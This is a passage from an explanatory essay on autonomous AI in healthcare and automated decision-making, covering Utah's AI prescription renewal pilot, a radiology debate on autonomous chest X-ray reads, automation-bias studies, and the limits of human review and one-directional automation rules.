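Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, took a position between the two. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises her commentary from March, in which she said the pilot had meaningful safeguards, including the staged review and the referral of complex cases. She objected that little was known about the system's performance and that nobody planned an independent evaluation. The state has since published results and started an outside evaluation, which partly addresses her objections.

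Her other concern was that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a check-up. A system could make no mistakes about renewals and still cause some patients to miss a blood pressure reading or a cancer screening. Comparing renewals with doctors' verdicts can't detect this, so the state would have to follow patients and count their check-ups.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks states should license AI prescribing systems. He told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He and other experts don't oppose AI prescribing but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. A commentary from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the same university, argues that exam scores are no longer a meaningful standard,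 because a model can pass and still behave unpredictably in practice. It recommends measuring those risks before deployment. A model's licence would also have to lapse when the developer changes the model, a condition with no close equivalent in the licensing of doctors.

### Radiologists vote on autonomy

In December 2025, at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, two radiologists from the University of Pennsylvania debated whether AI should read chest X-rays on its own. Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that Saurabh Jha argued it should, comparing a chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, which laboratories report without a pathologist confirming the number. For X-rays taken at the bedside, Jha wanted the AI to report only the position of tubes and lines, any change in the amount of air in the lungs, and any collapsed lung.

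The comparison is useful, but laboratories can release a blood count because they regularly run control samples with known values through the analyser. An X-ray program has no such daily check unless a hospital sets one up. Warren Gefter, who argued the other side, said autonomous AI would need reliable real-time detection of drift, which doesn't yet exist.

RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* reports an informal poll by the meeting's newsletter in which 68.4% of respondents agreed with Gefter that current models aren't ready for totally autonomous reading and 31.6% sided with Jha. It doesn't give the number of respondents or explain how they came to take part. There may have been as few as 19, since a 13 to 6 split would produce those percentages. Even if those 19 were a random sample of radiologists, the true share who agree with Gefter could be anywhere from about 46% to 85%. Readers who choose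 to answer a newsletter poll aren't a random sample, so more responses wouldn't necessarily make the result more representative.

The question was also very broad. Gefter accepts narrower uses, such as picking out normal X-rays or screening for tuberculosis where radiologists are scarce. A respondent could therefore vote with him and still approve of the Danish proposal to release normal X-rays automatically. The poll is reasonable evidence that many of the radiologists who responded distrust full autonomy, but it did not measure any program's error rate.

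Eun Kyoung (Amy) Hong of Stanford, whom the organisers asked to judge the debate, gave more specific reasons for caution. She had compared four generative models that write X-ray reports. Depending on the model, 28% to 67% of the reports were acceptable, and 5% to 55% contained hallucinations (statements that nothing in the input supports). These figures don't apply to a program that only sorts X-rays into normal and abnormal. Hong also said autonomy requires "zero hallucination", which no test, however large, could establish.

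### Objections to relying on average accuracy

Some objections would remain even if a checker made fewer mistakes than a person. The first is about irreversible harm, since a checker can make fewer errors than a reviewer but more fatal ones. When the Danish chest X-ray software and the radiologists' reports missed the same number of X-rays, the software still had about twice as many critical misses. This favours a human reviewer only if the reviewer would catch the fatal errors.

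Someone also has to be responsible for the software's mistakes. Normally, the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it, but Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability, though the company says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Mello told Marketplace that courts haven't settled who is responsible, mostly because no one has brought them the question (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026). A contract could assign liability without requiring a doctor to review each case, and the maker of the eye-screening system IDx-DR already accepts liability for its results. An injured patient who received money still wouldn't know why the software made the decision, so the company would also have to keep records that let someone investigate.

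A right to contest mostly helps correct errors that people know about and have a reason to object to, such as a wrongly refused loan. A patient rarely contests an unsuitable renewal, for the same reason that doctors rarely question a normal potassium result. The right also doesn't correct every false accusation, as the unread notices from MiDAS showed.

Novel cases are the hardest objection to answer with test results, because test sets contain few or none. A person may notice that something looks wrong, but probably not if they see only what the software has gathered, like the doctors in Utah's pilot.

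### What the human reviewer adds

The usual reply to these objections is that a human reviewer may add very little. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 payment requests in two months, after software flagged them. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to assess a medical claim. Cigna disputed the report and said these reviews took place after patients had received their treatment.

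Reviewers who look at each case may still defer to the machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from AI. In the main set, the researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
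|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

If a checker wrongly clears 100 items and reviewers perform like the most experienced group of radiologists, about 54 errors still get through. The radiologists were choosing among several categories, so the figures don't transfer exactly to a choice between release and hold. Wrong suggestions were also far more common than they would be from a good checker, and reviewers who see an error once a month might trust the software even more.

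In a more recent experiment, reported in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 doctors to receive language model advice that was either correct or contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Doctors given correct advice scored 85% and the others 73%, even though all of them had been trained to use AI. The study was small and used written cases, but it suggests that training alone doesn't solve the problem.

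Reviewers may lose their skill as well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients in the two periods may have differed, so AI may not explain the whole drop. If AI explains much of the drop, a hospital that relies on doctors to take over when its software fails should check that they still can.

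Adding a reviewer can make decisions less accurate. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses occurred mainly where the AI was better than the people. If a reviewer at a release gate can only stop items that the checker has passed, false releases can't increase, but false holds can. If the reviewer can also release items that the checker stopped, both errors can increase.

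In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight such policies expect of them. He proposes that agencies show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. The same requirement seems right for release gates. A hospital that keeps a radiologist to catch the software's mistakes should plant some mistakes and count how many the radiologist catches.

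Review also takes time. Suppose 1,000 patients ask for a 90-day renewal, and waiting for a doctor leaves 100 of them without their medicine for a week, a total of 700 patient-days without treatment. If software renewed all 1,000 prescriptions immediately and ten of the renewals were wrong, those ten patients could spend up to 900 days in total on an unsuitable drug. Whether the wait is worth it depends on the drug and on how many of the ten mistakes the doctor would have caught.

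### Automating only one direction

A common compromise is to let software approve requests but have a person decide any refusal. California has done this for health insurance since 2025. Software may help assess a claim, but only a physician or another qualified professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. A wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment.

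Doctronic's system follows the same pattern, since it can renew a prescription by itself but must refer doubtful cases to a doctor. But renewal, the decision it can make alone, is the one that can put a patient on the wrong drug, so the rule protects patients much less from prescribing software than from an insurer's software.

| Decision | Harm if software wrongly says yes | Harm if it wrongly says no | Safer answer to automate |
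|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a treatment? | The insurer overpays | A patient may go without care | Yes |
| Accept a vial? | A patient may get a contaminated drug | The factory loses a vial | No |
| Report an X-ray as normal? | Disease goes untreated | A radiologist reads a normal X-ray | No |
| Accuse someone of fraud? | An innocent person loses money | The state loses money | No |
| Renew an anticoagulant? | The patient may bleed | The patient may have a clot | Neither |

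The last row is the difficult one because stopping rivaroxaban suddenly raises the risk of a stroke, so refusing to renew it isn't a cautious default. If the patient has no signs of bleeding, a short renewal while a doctor reviews the case might be safer than a full renewal or a refusal.

Some laws also restrict automated decisions in only one direction. The British rules for law enforcement apply only to automated decisions that adversely affect the person whose data the police use. If a program wrongly classifies a violent man as no danger to his former partner, the decision doesn't adversely affect him, so these rules don't protect her.

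A system that automates only approvals can end up automating refusals too. Suppose a bank's software approves 700 of 1,000 loan applications and refers the other 300 to loan officers. The officers know that the software has already approved the good applicants, and they refuse 294 of the 300. A person formally made every refusal, but a referral now leads to refusal 98% of the time. This resembles the SCHUFA case, and a court might well treat the referral as the decision. The bank could test for this by adding some applications that the software would have approved to the officers' queue without marking them. If the officers refused many of those as well, they would be reacting to the referral rather than the applicant.
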